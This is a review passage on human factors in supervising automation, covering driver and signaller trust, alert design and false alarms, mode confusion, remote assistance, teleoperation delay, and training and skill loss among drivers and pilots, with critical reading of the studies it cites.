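Griffiths and colleagues suggest that trust may have risen as students became better at predicting what the automation would do. A simpler possibility is that the effect of trust is partly the effect of workload, because they analysed each rating in a separate model. In a quiet period, a student might feel less busy, trust the automation more and have more time to spot a conflict, even if trust had no effect on spotting it.

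These experiments are a poor basis for trying to improve supervision by adjusting operators' trust. They used nearly the same task and the same kind of participants, but their results conflict on whether trust should be raised or lowered. Körber's results do support warning drivers about a system's limits, but such a warning can work by telling drivers when to expect trouble, without necessarily lowering their general trust in the system.

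### Signallers who understand their automation

Evidence from people at work supports the emphasis on understanding, though less firmly than it may seem. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed 21 British rail signallers who had used Automated Route Setting (ARS) for at least five years. ARS sets train routes according to the timetable and decides which train goes first when some are late. Signallers watch it and can override individual decisions without switching it off, much as a driver can brake briefly and let the automation resume.

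An observer sat with each signaller for 90 minutes in the late afternoon and recorded every five seconds what they were doing. On average, signallers spent 48% of the time monitoring, 9% intervening, and 22% on things unrelated to signalling, such as chatting or making tea. The share of time spent intervening ranged from 1% to 19%. Signallers at the same workstation differed widely even though they handled nearly the same trains.

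Balfe and colleagues then compared how much signallers who intervened a lot and those who intervened little agreed with 19 statements about ARS. Those who intervened little were more likely to say that they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. They also found it more predictable and better at indicating what it was about to do. The groups did not differ in how competent they thought it was, and they differed on only one of six statements about reliability and competence. Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding distinguished the groups more than perceived reliability did.

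The ranking is uncertain because this comparison involved only 13 people, and the one reliability statement that differed did so almost as clearly as the statements about understanding. Overall trust differed too. Balfe and colleagues also compared all 19 statements across three kinds of activity, making 57 comparisons. They found nine significant differences, when about three could be expected by chance.

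Two other results make it harder to predict behaviour from trust. Signallers' overall trust in ARS was only neutral, and most thought it less competent than themselves, yet only one chose to work without it. They relied on it for routine traffic and took over when they expected it to make a bad decision. Unlike in the driving studies, signallers who monitored a lot did not differ in trust from those who monitored little. One reason may be that signallers can look away for a minute or two when no trains need a decision, while drivers have no such pauses.

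Nobody checked whether the interventions were necessary. Signallers who understood ARS and did not intervene may have known when it would work without their help, or they may have missed delays that a more active colleague would have prevented.

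## The design of alerts, displays and controls

How well operators understand their automation depends partly on its design. An interface for supervising automation has to get the operator's attention, show what the automation is doing, and let the operator intervene. A design may do one of these well and another badly. For example, a loud tone can bring a driver's eyes back to the road within a second without indicating whether the car is still steering. A remote assistant may fully understand a scene and still need half a minute to enter a path around an obstacle.

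### Reaching someone who is looking elsewhere

A visual signal works only if the operator is looking near it. If a driver who is reading a phone glances at the instruments every 6 seconds, a new icon will go unnoticed for 3 seconds on average. A tone or a vibration in the seat reaches the driver wherever they are looking.

Sound and vibration also compete less with what the driver is doing. According to Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory, two tasks interfere less if they use different senses, so someone who is reading has more attention to spare for a tone than for more text. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites two meta-analyses that fit this theory. In one, adding touch signals improved performance most when workload was high. In the other, vibration worked better than visual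 signals for take-over requests during visually demanding tasks. In Zhang and colleagues' estimates, drivers respond 0.5 to 1.4 seconds sooner to a sound than to a purely visual request.

However, loud music can mask a tone, and drivers can't feel a vibrating steering wheel when their hands are in their lap. A simple tone or vibration also gives the driver little information about what is wrong. Combining signals helps with both problems. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of seven combinations in which light, sound and vibration together produced the best take-overs. They also cite an experiment in which seat vibration made drivers react faster but steer less steadily.

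Vibration can also indicate where a hazard is. Wang and colleagues had 18 people monitor a simulated automated car and a simulated drone while up to three other vehicles converged on it. Participants watched camera views, wore a vest that vibrated at a point matching the hazard's direction, or used both. They rated their awareness about 0.8 standard deviations higher with the vest than with the cameras alone, and their workload did not differ significantly.

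These ratings are weak evidence that the vest helps people detect hazards. Participants also reported how many vehicles were approaching and from where, but Wang and colleagues do not say how accurate those reports were. Oddly, participants felt more aware with the screens off than with four camera views. The vest gave them the answer directly and was never wrong, so they may have been rating how easy the task felt. On a real car, the vest would probably depend on the same sensors as the automation and give no signal when those sensors missed an obstacle.

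### When most alerts are false

Operators have to believe an alert before they act on it, and this is hard to achieve for rare events. Suppose one in 1,000 of a system's checks involves a real hazard, and the system gives an alert for 99% of real hazards and 1% of harmless cases. In 100,000 checks, it would give 99 true alerts for the 100 real hazards and 999 false ones for the 99,900 harmless cases, so only about 9% of its alerts would be true.

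In general,

share of alerts that are true = p·H / [p·H + (1 − p)·F]

where p is the share of checks with a real hazard, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. Raising the hit rate to 100% barely changes the result, because nearly all the alerts come from the harmless cases. Reducing false alarms helps much more. But with the same sensors and software, the designer can do that only by demanding stronger evidence before each alert, and the system then misses more hazards.

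The table shows this trade-off for a system whose ability to tell hazards from harmless cases stays the same (d′ = 4.65). It assumes that the evidence follows a bell curve for both hazards and harmless cases.

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Alerts per 100,000 checks | Share of alerts that are true | Missed hazards per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 1,098 | 9% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 94% | 194 | 49% | 6 |
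| 0.01% | 82% | 92 | 89% | 18 |

The best threshold for an alert depends partly on what the operator is doing. A Level 2 driver who is watching the road can catch some hazards the system misses, but a Level 3 driver who is reading cannot. A false take-over request only annoys the Level 3 driver and interrupts the reading for a few seconds, so a Level 3 car should be set to alert more readily, even if that means more false alarms. Uber built in a delay before emergency braking on the assumption that the safety driver would be attentive, but the safety driver in Tempe was not.

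False alarms may lead people to ignore alerts or respond to them slowly, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. In 2009, Wickens and colleagues looked for this effect in records of the alerts that warn working air traffic controllers when two aircraft may come too close. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts without a response. But the study found no evidence that they ignored more of the true alerts or took longer to respond, and they had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert came.

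This is reassuring for air traffic control but only slightly so for drivers. Controllers are already watching the traffic, so they can judge an alert against what they know. They can also see why many false alerts occur, for example when an aircraft is climbing towards another but is about to level off as instructed. A driver who has been reading lacks this knowledge and has to look up and search the road to check whether the alert is true. The controllers' alerts were also true much more often than those in the example, where 9% were true.

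One compromise is to give a mild cue early and a strong one later, since a mild cue can be wrong more often without doing much harm. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers with two-stage warnings had better awareness and less stress during take-overs than drivers with a single warning.

### A missing alert in Coventry

In Bogg and Birrell's experiment, a coloured border around the video from each car alerted the remote monitors in stages. It was green while the car was moving, turned amber once the car had stood still for 10 seconds, and turned red if the software could not tell whether the car would be able to move again.

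Bogg and Birrell expected the amber border to help people notice cars that needed help. To test this, they left the border unchanged during one car's last stop in each trial. For each participant, half of these stops were meant to prompt an intervention, and the other half were harmless but about as long.

Monitors intervened more without the amber border, whether or not the car needed help, which was the opposite of what Bogg and Birrell expected. They attribute this to an urge to act on an unresolved situation, which would also explain why longer stops drew more interventions. They think the amber border counteracted that urge by suggesting that the car had registered the delay. The instructions support this, since participants had learned that amber meant the stop was probably temporary.

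A simpler explanation is that the unchanged border looked like a fault. Participants had learned that green meant a moving car, so calling for help would be sensible when a car with a green border stood still for most of a minute. The altered stops also came at the end of a car's video, so participants' experience earlier in the trial may explain some of the difference.

On either explanation, the amber border made monitors less likely to step in, whether or not they should have. A signal that reassures people while a passenger is slowly getting in will also reassure them while a car is stuck. Bogg and Birrell suggest displaying a confirming message when the car is performing as expected and no message when it is uncertain. The software would have to detect its own uncertainty, and a monitor who saw no message couldn't tell whether the car was uncertain or the data link had broken.

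### When the car's message is wrong

The text message from the car influenced monitors more than the border or the timer did. Monitors helped 92% of the time when the message requested help, and left the car alone 94% of the time when it did not.

Such high agreement is useful if the messages are right, but one reason to employ monitors is to catch the ones that are wrong. Bogg and Birrell did not report separately how people responded to right and wrong messages. A pessimistic assumption is that monitors follow both equally often. If 950 of 1,000 stuck cars requested help and the other 50 did not, monitors would then send help to 874 of the 950 and 3 of the 50, or 877 in total. Passing every request straight to a remote assistant would help 950. The monitors would find three cars that the software missed but fail to send help to 76 that it had correctly identified.

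Real monitors would probably do better, because the video can reveal that a message is wrong, but they might not do much better. The airline pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire warning also had correct instrument readings in front of them. Testing this would require making some messages wrong on purpose and counting how many the monitors caught.

One possible remedy is to hide the car's message until the monitor has judged the scene. Some of Kerstholt and Passenier's maritime students similarly had to enter readings before they received a diagnosis. The extra step would lengthen every stop, so it makes more sense for decisions with serious consequences, such as whether to pass a school bus.

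### Explaining what the automation is doing

A wrong message is easier to catch if the operator can see the reasons behind it. Researchers call automation transparent if its display shows what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments that compared more and less transparent versions of the same automation. In one, the basic version showed only a plan for a group of unmanned vehicles. A second version added the reasons for the plan, and a third added the plan's predicted outcome and how uncertain that prediction was.

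The benefit depended on what people had to do.

| Participants' task | Experiments | Effect of more transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject proposals | 6 | Mostly better decisions, no added workload |
| Supervise and step in when necessary | 5 | Mostly better performance, awareness the same or better |
| Only watch | 6 | Unclear, since few measured performance |

The evidence is weaker than one would expect from 17 experiments. Twelve of them used people who were not experts in the task, and about half concerned military work. Only two involved automated cars, and their participants only watched, so the review cannot show whether transparency helps a Level 2 driver intervene. Van de Merwe and colleagues also compared the direction of the effects but did not pool their sizes.

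More information can also make supervision worse. The review includes three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear operators. In the first two, displays next to each piece of equipment showed what its automation was doing, and operators responded faster and detected more problems. In the third, separate screens described what the plant-wide automation was doing. Operators with these screens detected fewer deviations in the plant, perhaps because they had to watch both the plant and the automation. A car that explains its manoeuvres in dashboard text has a similar problem, because the driver has to look away from the road to read it.

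In one of the two civil aviation experiments, people playing the role of controllers had fewer conflicts between aircraft when the computer's advice was more transparent. In the other, airline pilots assessed airports that software had suggested for diverted flights, and with more transparency they checked the suggestions less. Checking less saves time if the explanation gives pilots what they need to judge the suggestion, but an explanation that only makes the suggestion more persuasive encourages complacency. Researchers can't tell which has happened by counting checks, so they also have to test whether people reject bad suggestions.

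### Mode confusion in the cockpit

Explanations help little if the operator is mistaken about what the automation is set to do. Most automation has several modes and responds differently to the same input or situation depending on the mode. Mode confusion occurs when the operator believes the system is in one mode but it is in another.

A display that made two modes easy to confuse may have contributed to a crash near Strasbourg in 1992, which killed 87 people. On the Airbus A320 involved, pilots used the same knob to set either the angle of descent or the vertical speed, depending on the mode. The display showed −3.3 for a descent of 3.3 degrees and −33 for a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. At an assumed 150 knots, a 3.3-degree descent is about 900 feet a minute. French investigators could not establish why the aircraft descended so steeply, but they considered confusion between the two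 modes a likely explanation. Airbus later changed the display to show vertical speed with four digits.

Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied how airline pilots used cockpit automation in the 1990s. Pilots coped well with routine flights but had gaps in their knowledge of how the automation's modes behaved in unusual situations. Automatic mode changes were a particular problem because the aircraft could start doing something different when the pilot had not just pressed a button.

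Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Wickens later recorded airline pilots' eye movements in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots looked at basic flight data, such as speed and altitude, far more than at the indications of which mode was active. They often failed to check that the aircraft had accepted a mode they had selected, and they missed automatic changes. Some looked at an indication without working out what it meant for the flight. Larger or brighter text would help pilots check their selections and notice automatic changes, but it would not help them work out what an indication meant.

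Drivers have fewer modes to keep track of than pilots, but usually much less time to discover a mistake.

### Mode confusion in the car

*Multimodal interface and reliability displays* (Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues, 2023) simulated a Level 2 system whose automatic steering was suspended in sharp bends and where lane markings had worn away. The cruise control stayed on, and the steering resumed by itself when conditions improved. A driver could therefore be wrong about whether they or the system was steering.

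Such a mistake can matter within a second. If the wheels straighten in a bend, the car moves towards the outside of its lane by about

(speed × time)² / (2 × radius of the bend)

If automated steering is suspended on a curve with a radius of 300 metres, a car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), 0.85 metres from the edge of its lane, would reach that edge in 0.9 seconds if it continued straight. A signal at the moment steering is suspended is too late for many drivers, which is the argument for displaying a limit before the car reaches it.

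Monsaingeon and colleagues tested such a display with 40 drivers aged 39 to 65, who used a simulator once a week for three weeks. One group had a basic display showing which systems were on. The other group also saw a cloud that turned from yellow to red as a limit approached, with text explaining the cause and what to do. When the automated steering was suspended, this group heard two falling notes, or three if the cruise control had also stopped, and felt the steering wheel jerk.

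| Measure | Basic display | Display of limits |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing that the system cannot handle every bend (0 to 10) | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Knowing that the cruise control cannot always brake enough (0 to 10) | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Workload (0 to 60) | 16.2 | 21.6 |
| Median change in trust (10-point scale) | 0 | +1 |
| Distance from lane centre after suspension, fog, last drive | 0.43 m | 0.29 m |
| Distance from lane centre after suspension, bend, last drive | 0.65 m | 0.64 m |
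| Distance from lane centre after suspension, worn markings, last drive | 1.14 m | 1.01 m |

The display of limits helped drivers learn that some limits existed, but not which part of the system would stop. The groups did not differ significantly on the questions that came closest to testing for mode confusion, such as whether the cruise control also switches off in a sharp bend. Drivers may have had too little time to take in the details. Their knowledge improved for bends and traffic jams, where the information stayed on the screen for 20 and 8 seconds respectively, but not for fog and worn markings, where it appeared for only 3 seconds.

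Better knowledge did not lead to better driving either. Drivers with the display of limits kept to their lane significantly better only in fog, where they knew no more than the others. Perhaps they noticed the cloud in their peripheral vision, or responded to the notes and vibrations. The same group had all of these cues, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Practice had a clearer effect. By the last drive, both groups kept to their lane better in bends and where the markings were worn.

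Drivers whose display reminded them more often of the system's limits came to trust it more. This seems to conflict with Körber's experiment, in which an introduction that emphasized the car's limits was part of an attempt to lower trust. But drivers learn from an advance warning only that the car may fail, whereas they also learned from this display when it might. A driver can reasonably trust a system more if its failures are easier to predict.

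### Answering a car's request

A driver or pilot who takes over usually has familiar controls within reach. Remote assistants need new controls because they have to convey a decision to a car that keeps driving itself.

Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2023) tested a workplace with six monitors and a touchscreen at the German Aerospace Center, in *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*. All 34 participants had the engineering qualifications German law requires for supervising driverless vehicles. They handled three kinds of request: confirming that a car could drive through a puddle, setting points for a path around a parked vehicle, and choosing a new route when a road was closed.

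In some trials, participants also did a memory task, which stood in for other work such as a second request. They heard a digit every 5 seconds and had to say whether it matched the previous one or, in the harder version, whether it matched the one before that. The table gives the average time in seconds from accepting a request to resolving it.

| Request | No memory task | Easier memory task | Harder memory task |
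|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the car can go on | 33 | 29 | 34 |
| Set points for a path | 51 | 47 | 54 |
| Choose a new route | 46 | 45 | 54 |

Participants took another 6 to 7.5 seconds to accept a request, and the memory task did not significantly change this. Resolving a request took 6.8 seconds longer with the harder memory task than with the easier one. Neither resolution time differed significantly from the time with no memory task, but this comparison is unreliable. Participants did the trials without a memory task first, so practice may have hidden some of the delay the task caused.

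The time an assistant took depended more on what they had to enter than on the memory task. Setting points took about 18 seconds longer than confirming that the car could go on. At 3,000 requests an hour, saving 10 seconds on each would free about eight assistants.

At the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Nick, Käppler and Deml compared three ways of instructing a car (*Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*). Eighteen people watched recordings of six real traffic situations and used a pen on a touchscreen to tell the car what to do. They could draw the path the car should take, tap a series of points, or classify the obstacle as free space, a fixed object or a moving one.

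Classifying the obstacle took 28 seconds on average, drawing a path took 34, and tapping points took 36. These differences were not statistically significant, although people rated classification as less work than the other two. They liked tapping points least. Some found it unintuitive, perhaps because nothing indicated how many points to set or how far apart.

This differs from the ROADS experiment, in which drawing a route was more demanding than clicking points. The equipment probably explains the difference, since participants in ROADS drew with a mouse and those in Karlsruhe used a pen. If so, designers should be wary of general claims that one method of instruction is best.

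Nick and colleagues also asked participants which information mattered. Every participant rated the front camera view 7 out of 7. The map averaged 1.7 and information about passengers 1.2, but none of the six situations required knowing anything about the passengers. In Coventry, where passenger stops caused so many unnecessary interventions, monitors asked for a view of the people getting in and out, which was the information they most lacked. The Karlsruhe ratings alone are therefore not enough reason to remove passenger information from an interface.

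Both German experiments measured how fast people responded and how they felt about the interface, but not how often they gave the car a wrong instruction. The assistant who responded to the Waymo car's prompt about the school bus in Austin only had to answer yes or no, and still gave the wrong answer. A control that is quicker to use may make such mistakes easier to make if it removes the pause in which the assistant would have looked again.

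### Driving from a video picture

Remote drivers depend on their display more than assistants do, because they have to steer by it. Flat video makes distances hard to judge, and one solution is to add data from lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. In *Revisiting Direct Control*, Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki (2026) had 18 people remotely drive a real, car-sized vehicle around a course of cones in a car park. Each drove one lap with camera views only, one with a lidar image only, and one with a front camera view beside an overhead lidar image.

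| Measure | Cameras | Lidar | Camera and lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability (0 to 100) | 65 | 51 | 78 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 43 | 48 | 35 |
| Time for the lap | 149 s | 168 s | 144 s |
| Collisions per lap | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Distance from the stop line | 45 cm | 28 cm | 27 cm |

People preferred the combined view and rated it significantly more usable than cameras or lidar alone. The evidence that it improved their driving is weaker. They were significantly faster with it than with lidar alone, but not significantly faster than with cameras alone. They also stopped closer to the line with both views that included lidar, as one would expect if lidar makes distances easier to judge, but Kuczma and colleagues found no significant difference in driving except in time.

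Kuczma and colleagues conclude that the combined view maximises safety margins, but this goes further than their results. The number of collisions did not differ significantly between the views, and the average was lowest with cameras alone. They also removed extreme values from the other measurements so that unusual manoeuvres would not distort the averages, but those manoeuvres may be the most important ones in a study of safety. More than one collision per lap on a 40-metre course also suggests that beginners find it hard to judge a vehicle's edges from a screen with any of the three views.

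### The effect of network delay

A remote driver sees the road after a delay, and each command then takes time to reach the car. Even if the driver reacted instantly, the car could not respond to an event on the road until both delays had passed. In that time, the car travels a distance equal to its speed multiplied by the total delay.

| Delay | At 16 km/h | At 50 km/h | At 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
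| 170 ms | 0.8 m | 2.4 m | 4.7 m |
| 289 ms | 1.3 m | 4.0 m | 8.0 m |
| 495 ms | 2.2 m | 6.9 m | 13.8 m |
| 700 ms | 3.1 m | 9.7 m | 19.4 m |

Researchers disagree on how much delay is acceptable. *Operating in the Unknown* (Jernberg and Andersson, 2025) cites earlier reviews in which some studies found that delays above 170 milliseconds harmed performance and others judged up to 250 tolerable. A skilled driver may manage with 300 milliseconds, and simple low-speed tasks may be possible with 500. Above 700 milliseconds, continuous driving seems impossible in any situation.

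The limits vary partly because delay affects steering differently from braking. A late braking command costs a fixed distance. When steering, the driver sees the effect of each correction late, is tempted to add more, and then has to steer back. In a simple model, the driver removes a sideways error at a rate proportional to the error they last saw:

rate of change of error now = −k × error one delay ago

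The car returns to its path without overshooting only if the strength of the driver's corrections, k, multiplied by the total delay is no more than about 0.37. If the driver's own reactions add 200 milliseconds, k can be as high as 1.3 per second with a network delay of 75 milliseconds, but only 0.5 per second with a network delay of 495 milliseconds. At the longer delay, the driver has to correct about two and a half times more gently, which is easy on a wide, straight road and difficult between parked cars.

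Jernberg and Andersson examined whether people notice the delay. In three simulator experiments, 114 people drove through a town and the countryside, with hazards such as a child running out from behind a bus. The delay varied between laps, from 74 to 289 milliseconds. Most participants were not told this, and only three of them said they suspected a delay. Others thought the brakes had become stiff or that they were getting tired. The 26 people who knew about the delay performed about as well as those who did not, so drivers seem to adapt to it without recognising it.

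In a fourth experiment, 18 people in a laboratory drove a real vehicle on a test track 36 kilometres away, with delays of 155, 295 and 495 milliseconds. Most noticed a change at 495 milliseconds, though one noticed no difference between any of the laps.

Jernberg and Andersson consider delays of up to 289 milliseconds manageable after a short learning period. Their evidence is mainly what participants said, and participants drove the same course several times, so they knew where the hazards would come. The test track had no other traffic. The delay also stayed the same throughout each lap. Drivers can learn to allow for a constant delay, but probably not for one that keeps changing, as it can on a mobile network.

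If people blame the brakes or their own tiredness when the connection gets worse, a company cannot rely on them to slow down. It could instead measure the delay and limit the car's speed automatically. For example, to keep the distance the car travels during the delay below 2 metres, the limit would be about 25 km/h for a delay of 289 milliseconds and 15 km/h for 495 milliseconds.

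## Training, experience and individual differences

People who drive a car by video seem to get used to a constant delay within a few laps. Experience can also mean practice at taking over, knowledge of what the system can't do, or skill at driving or flying by hand. People gain all of these through training and can lose them again. Training can't change a person's age, and spatial ability (the ability to picture where objects are and how they would look from elsewhere) is fairly stable in adults. Employers can select for these traits, and designers can allow for them.

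### Practice at taking over

In Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis, drivers were one second faster at their second take-over than at their first. But both take-overs typically happened in one laboratory session, while the owner of a Level 3 car might go a year without an urgent request to take over.

Part of that second probably comes from expectation. Drivers who have just had one request know that another may come, and in the same meta-analysis, drivers who could anticipate a request were about half a second faster. They would lose that advantage after a year without an urgent request.

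Skill also fades without practice. Suppose the whole second comes from skill, and half of what remains disappears every two months. After a year, the driver keeps 0.5⁶ of it, or less than 0.02 seconds. With a practice session every three months, about 0.35 seconds would be left just before the next one. The two-month figure is an assumption, and measuring the real one would require experiments that call drivers back after months without a take-over. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021) describes the same problem in the military, where soldiers have to stay prepared for tasks they may never perform outside training.

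A single practice take-over may still be worthwhile before someone first uses the system. In a 2017 study, Sebastian Hergeth and colleagues gave 110 people different introductions to take-over requests. The introductions helped more at the first take-over than at the second, presumably because everyone had experienced a real one by the second.

### Learning the system's limits

Using a system seems to teach drivers more than reading about it. Papadimitriou and colleagues describe a simulator experiment by Koustanaï and colleagues in which 28 experienced drivers used a system that warned of collisions ahead. Of those who knew nothing about the system, 40% crashed, compared with 20% of those who had read a description and none of those who had also tried it. Each group had about nine people, so these percentages are roughly four, two and no drivers, and the order of the groups is more believable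 than the size of the differences.

Practice may also reduce the harm from too much trust. Payre and colleagues had 69 people use a fully automated car in a simulator. Among those given a simple practice session, people who trusted the car more took longer to regain control in an emergency. Payre and colleagues found no such correlation among those given more elaborate practice, but this is weak evidence that the training removed it, because the group was only part of a small sample. Manzey and colleagues found that people who experienced automation failures during training were less complacent afterwards. This fits the finding that British rail signallers who understood their automation intervened less, but the direction of cause is clearer in Manzey's study because the training came first.

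### Owners after months of use

Someone who uses Level 2 automation every day learns how it behaves, but may also get used to looking away because so many trips are uneventful. Some evidence supports both effects. Larsson and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers with experience of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, braked sooner for a car that cut in than drivers new to it. By the end of a month-long trial that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published in 2020, drivers using Volvo's Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, though only ten people drove the Volvo.

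Papadimitriou and colleagues cite two further studies that suggest drivers become less attentive with experience. Dixit and colleagues found that reaction times in Californian test cars rose with the distance driven. Xiong and colleagues found that early adopters of adaptive cruise control who used it in risky ways trusted it more and responded later to critical events. However, the first study involved test drivers, and the second compared types of user without following them over time. A month is also short compared with the years that people keep a car.

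If owners become more skilled and less attentive at the same time, their average response time could improve while their driving becomes more dangerous. In a hypothetical example, a hazard requires a response within 3 seconds.

| | New owner | Experienced owner |
|---|---|---|
| Response time when watching the road | 2.4 s | 1.8 s |
| Response time when looking away | 3.9 s | 3.8 s |
| Share of time looking away | 10% | 30% |
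| Average response time | 2.55 s | 2.40 s |
| Share of hazards met too late | 10% | 30% |

The experienced owner responds faster in both states and on average, but responds too late three times as often. Studies of long-term owners therefore have to record where people look as well as how fast they respond.

### Which flying skills pilots lose

Most car owners still steer and brake by hand on some trips, but airline pilots can go for months with little manual flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested how this affects pilots' flying skills. Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. A second pilot carried out tasks on request but offered no advice.

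Only two of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised with neither the autopilot nor the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make. None practised navigating with the older radio beacons they had to use in part of the test.

| Task | Significant errors |
|---|---|
| Keep to assigned speeds on arrival, autopilot on | 4 of 48 |
| The same by hand, with the flight director | 11 of 48 |
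| The same by hand, without the flight director | 7 of 48 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 |
| Stay at the assigned altitude despite a faulty altimeter | 12 of 16 |

The pilots' hand-flying skills were rusty but largely intact. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next, and only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and climb away without a navigation error. Nearly all could tune the beacons, so the errors were not simply due to forgetting how the equipment worked.

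Noticing a fault was also easier than dealing with it. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong when the altimeter began to lag. Eleven checked it against the other altimeters in the cockpit, but seven of them still left their assigned altitude, as did all five who did not check.

These numbers don't measure how much skill the pilots had lost, because nobody had tested them on the same tasks years earlier. Navigating by beacon may be harder than holding a speed. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 study that provides better evidence of loss. In that study, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots' hand control held up well, but their memory for procedures and other mental skills had deteriorated significantly.

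Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots could keep their mental skills by following what the automation does. In their study of 16 pilots, those whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (r = 0.56, 95% confidence interval about 0.1 to 0.8). The correlation may also arise because some pilots are less attentive in everything they do. Another option is to automate less. The Army review by Chen and colleagues cites Manzey and colleagues' advice to use medium levels of automation where operators need to keep their manual skills, because people performed worse on returning to manual control after the highest level.

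### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France Airbus A330 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. According to the French investigators' final report, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning that air no longer flowed smoothly over the wings and they lost much of their lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The original fault lasted only about a minute, but the crew never identified the stall. The pilot kept pulling back on the stick for most of the descent, and all 228 people on board died.

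The two co-pilots had not trained at high altitude in flying by hand or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. An aircraft responds differently in thin air, so hand control learned near the ground did not fully prepare them. The crash involved failures of both hand control and reasoning, because the first movements of the controls were too large and the crew then failed to work out what was happening. The stall warning was also a problem. It stopped when the measured speed became very low and started again when the pilot lowered the nose, so lowering the nose seemed wrong even though it was the right action.

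The Air France accident added to a debate about whether pilots were losing basic flying skills (AeroSafety World, 2013). Casner and colleagues included a similar fault in their test by blocking the system that supplies all the airspeed readings. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Unlike the Air France pilot, 14 lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added thrust. Half of the 16 set off the warning at least four times.

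### Rehearsed emergencies

Pilots practise emergencies regularly, but they often know which one is coming. Papadimitriou and colleagues cite two studies in which pilots responded well to abnormal events presented the way they were in training, but poorly when similar events came unexpectedly. In Casner and colleagues' test, pilots whose airline training included puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others, perhaps because they had practised only a few familiar faults.

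A Dutch simulator experiment with 20 airline pilots tested whether varied, unpredictable practice prepares pilots better for surprises. All of them practised handling engine and rudder failures for about half an hour. One group knew in advance which failure would come and repeated it several times in a row. The other group practised varied, alternating failures and often had to work out what had gone wrong. Everyone then faced a new combination of the same problems without warning. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice.

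This difference is very large for half an hour of training. But the test came right after the practice, and the groups didn't differ in how they handled an unrelated fault in the airspeed reading. Varied practice seems to have taught pilots how the aircraft behaves with uneven thrust rather than how to handle surprise in general. This is a reason for drivers to practise several kinds of failure, including some without a take-over request.

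### Age

Findings conflict on whether older drivers are slower to take over. In the Munich experiment, which tested 72 drivers in different densities of traffic, half were 28 or younger and half were 60 or older. The older drivers took over as quickly as the younger ones, braked more often and harder, and kept a larger margin to the obstacle. In Li and colleagues' 2018 simulator study of 76 drivers, older drivers took longer to respond and decide.

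One possible reason is that older people can make up for slower processing with experience and caution when the situation allows. Older laboratory volunteers may also be fitter than other drivers their age. In any case, an average difference of a few tenths of a second would matter less than giving the slowest drivers of any age enough time to respond.

### Spatial ability and attention control

Remote staff have to use several screens to work out where each vehicle is and what surrounds it, so spatial ability should matter more to them than to drivers. The US Army has studied this in simulations where one person supervises several robots with the help of a software agent called RoboLeader.

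In *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control* (Chen, Barnes and Kenny, 2011), people managed four ground robots with advice that was 60% or 90% reliable. Those with higher spatial ability did better at finding targets and changing routes, the two tasks that took the most visual scanning. Attention control, the ability to choose what to attend to and switch when necessary, mattered more for secondary tasks such as answering messages and watching gauges.

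Automation can change who performs best. In *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2013) had 30 people supervise a convoy of three vehicles while looking for armed people nearby. A software agent called RoboLeader gave no help, kept the vehicles the right distance apart, or did that and proposed new routes. People with low spatial ability improved as RoboLeader did more, while those with high spatial ability got worse at the highest level of automation. Only people who reported good attention control benefited from more automation. The attention control scores came from a questionnaire, so they partly measured confidence. The study also divided the same 30 people into high and low groups on several traits, which makes chance differences more likely.

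Studies outside driving suggest how large the effect might be. *Training SONAR spatial interpretation using virtual reality* found a correlation of 0.32 between skill at mentally rotating shapes and accuracy on the harder sonar problems. If the same correlation held for remote assistants, hiring only applicants who scored in the top half on a mental rotation test would raise average performance by about a quarter of a standard deviation (0.32 × 0.8), a useful but modest gain. Experience may matter more. In *The influence of spatial ability and experience on performance*, which used a spacecraft-docking simulator, experts outperformed novices throughout, and mental rotation was related to overall performance among the novices.

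The benefit may also depend on age. *Age-Related Differences in Multiple Task Monitoring* reports that mental rotation correlated 0.51 with accuracy at tracking several counters among young adults, but only 0.05 among older ones. A selection test that works for applicants in their twenties may therefore work poorly for older applicants.

### Qualifying as a controller or remote operator

Air traffic controllers go through selection and long training. In the United States, applicants normally have to be under 31 and pass an aptitude test as well as medical and security checks. Most do their initial training at the FAA's academy. Trainees then handle live traffic under supervision, often for two to three years, before they qualify to work alone. The qualification is for a particular facility, so a controller who moves to another has to train again.

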